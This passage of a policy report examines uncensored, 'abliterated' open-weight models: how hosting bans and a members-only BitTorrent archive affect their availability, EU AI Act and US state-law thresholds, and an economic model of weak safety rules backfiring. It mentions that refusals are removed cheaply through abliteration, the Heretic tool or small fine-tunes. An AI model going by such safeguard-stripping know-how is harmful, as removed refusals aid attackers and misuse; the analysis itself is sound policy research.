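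Civitai's later ban couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* treats the surviving copies as a lasting effect of the site's early rules. The ban still seems to have reduced the supply considerably. Only about a tenth of the deleted models had turned up on the Hub, and those were much harder to find. The actual number of surviving models is higher, because 404 Media checked one site while the archivists were still at work, and people could also have kept private copies.

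Removing a single uncensored language model doesn't stop people from getting one. After one of Audnai's uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 was removed, the other remained available, and anyone with suitable hardware can use Heretic to make a replacement. Removing whole accounts might have a larger effect at first, since a handful of them receive most of the downloads of uncensored models. Other people could upload the same files again, but users would have to find them. Many people seem to use whichever uncensored models Ollama lists, which suggests they wouldn't look very hard.

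Some enthusiasts are already preparing for Hugging Face to remove models. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only site whose users share models through BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another instead of from a central host. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy exists. At the end of November the catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them abliterated, and all the original repositories were still on the Hugging Face Hub. If Hugging Face did ban uncensored models, a site like this would keep them available to people willing to apply for membership.

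A host can therefore probably reduce casual use of uncensored models much more than determined misuse.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, including open ones. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

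Open models are exempt from much of the documentation the AI Act requires, unless they pose systemic risk. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as charging too, unless the developer does it strictly for security and makes no money from it. A developer that adds a login to track who downloads its model could therefore lose the exemption, depending on what else it does with the data.

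People who modify a model have hardly any duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so someone fine-tuning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need more than 3.3 trillion to exceed that threshold. Ten million tokens, about 330,000 times fewer, is plenty for removing refusals, and abliteration removes them without any retraining.

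A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small changes to a model "should not be unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). That makes sense for a company adapting a model to its own documents. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because removing a safeguard takes much less of it than building one.

The American state laws are similar in this respect.

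| | Developer of a typical open-weight model | Developer of the largest models | Hobbyist who removes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and a summary of training data | Also risk testing, risk reduction and incident reports | No duties as a model provider |
| California's SB 53 | None | Incident reports, plus a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | None |
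| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | A safety framework and incident reports if revenue exceeds $500 million | None |

SB 53 applies to developers who have themselves used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. A large company could conceivably reach that threshold by modifying someone else's model, but an ordinary fine-tuner could not. Other laws, such as those on hacking and child abuse imagery, still apply to what people do with a modified model.

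Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules by inspecting models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The one-third threshold comes from non-binding guidelines, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. So far the Commission has focused on closed models. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

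In the United States, the dispute is over whether to restrict open weights at all. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* reports that the break-in at Hugging Face revived the dispute and that the government is considering a ban. Supporters of restrictions can cite the help these models now give attackers. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, complained that capabilities close to the best are available "to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". But Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, which opponents of restrictions can cite in reply. Huang co-wrote an open letter arguing that open weights spread access to AI and keep a few companies from controlling it. Congress had passed no restrictions by early December.

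### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule can make products less safe if it covers only some of the companies involved. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a developer who builds a general model and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can add more safety before selling the product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.

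In the simplest version, buyers pay only for safety. The following example rescales one from the paper. Each point of safety brings in $1, which the two companies share equally, and adding x points costs x²/100 dollars, so each point costs more than the one before. If the developer provides d points and the finished product has s, their profits are:

Developer: s/2 − d²/100

Specialist: s/2 − (s − d)²/100

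Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until another point would cost more than the 50 cents it earns, so it stops at 25 points. The developer also provides 25, giving the product 50 points of safety in total.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to have at least 40 points, fewer than it already has. The developer can then provide none, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 40 alone to sell anything. The developer's revenue falls from $25 to $20, but it saves $6.25 in costs, so its profit rises from $18.75 to $20. Before the rule, providing none would have left the developer with only $12.50, because the specialist would have stopped at 25 points.

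| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 | $18.75 |
| 30 for the product | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 | $18.75 |
| 40 for the product | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20.00 | $4.00 |
| 49 for the product | 0 | 49 | 49 | $24.50 | $0.49 |
| 60 for the product | 5 | 55 | 60 | $29.73 | $0 |
| 40 for the developer's model | 40 | 25 | 65 | $16.50 | $26.25 |
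| 50 for the model and 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25.00 | $25.00 |

In this example, the rule backfires at any minimum between 37.5 and 50 points. Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs rise in this way, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire under any revenue split that gives each company a share. They found the same effect in simulations where buyers also paid for performance. Tsoy's model, in which firms pay for accidents, does not have this effect.

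The bottom row shows how regulation can help everyone. Both companies would earn more if both did more safety work, because each shares in the revenue from the other's effort. But the specialist acts last, and if it promised to add 50 points, it would do better by breaking that promise. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could be why some companies ask for regulation.

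Open-weight models violate several of the economic model's assumptions. In the economic model, the specialist can add safety but never remove it, so there is nobody like Audnai. Its buyers also pay for safety, which many hobbyists wouldn't. Its developer gets a share of the specialist's revenue, but a developer who gives the weights away gets none. Under the economic model, such a developer would do no safety work even without a rule for specialists, so adding one couldn't make it do less.

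The result applies better to developers who benefit indirectly from safety, as Alibaba may through its cloud business. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply mainly to the companies that supply or use the finished system. An open-weight developer could respond by leaving more of the safety work to those companies. There is no evidence yet that any developer has done so. The Act won't take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

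### Whether strict rules push users to foreign models

Critics of regulation argue that rules bind only the developers who obey them, so users will switch to less restricted models from abroad, usually from China. In their view, the country with the rules then loses influence over AI without making anyone safer.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 after guardrails on American models blocked its requests, the best-documented example of such a move. The American developers had chosen to add those guardrails without any law requiring them.

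The general rise of Chinese models is weaker evidence because they overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, before SB 53 took effect and a year before the EU could impose fines.

The number of users a safety rule drives away should depend on what the rule requires. A rule that developers publish a summary of their training data gives users no reason to leave, because it doesn't make a model refuse anything. If the rule instead banned releasing the weights of powerful American models, people who want to run such a model on their own machines would have to choose mostly from Chinese ones, and many would switch to them. Companies that distrust Chinese models might pay for a closed American model instead.

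Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 safety training, so foreign models may not stay less restricted. The AI Act also applies to foreign developers who offer models in the EU, though the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business there.

The opposing claim is that rules protect careful developers from losing users to careless ones. The bottom row of the table supports this in theory, and the American seat belt standard is a real example. For open models the evidence is indirect. Civitai accepted losses when it banned models of real people, and some of those models moved to Hugging Face, whose policy didn't explicitly forbid them. If the same rule had covered both sites, Civitai would have had less to lose from its ban, and the archivists would have had to move their copies to a more obscure site.

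Hugging Face's download logs could help settle the matter. If a developer made a model stricter to comply with the AI Act, researchers could compare downloads of that model and its foreign rivals, inside and outside the EU, before and after the change. No one seems to have published such a comparison, and current laws require so little of most open-weight developers that there may not yet be much to measure.
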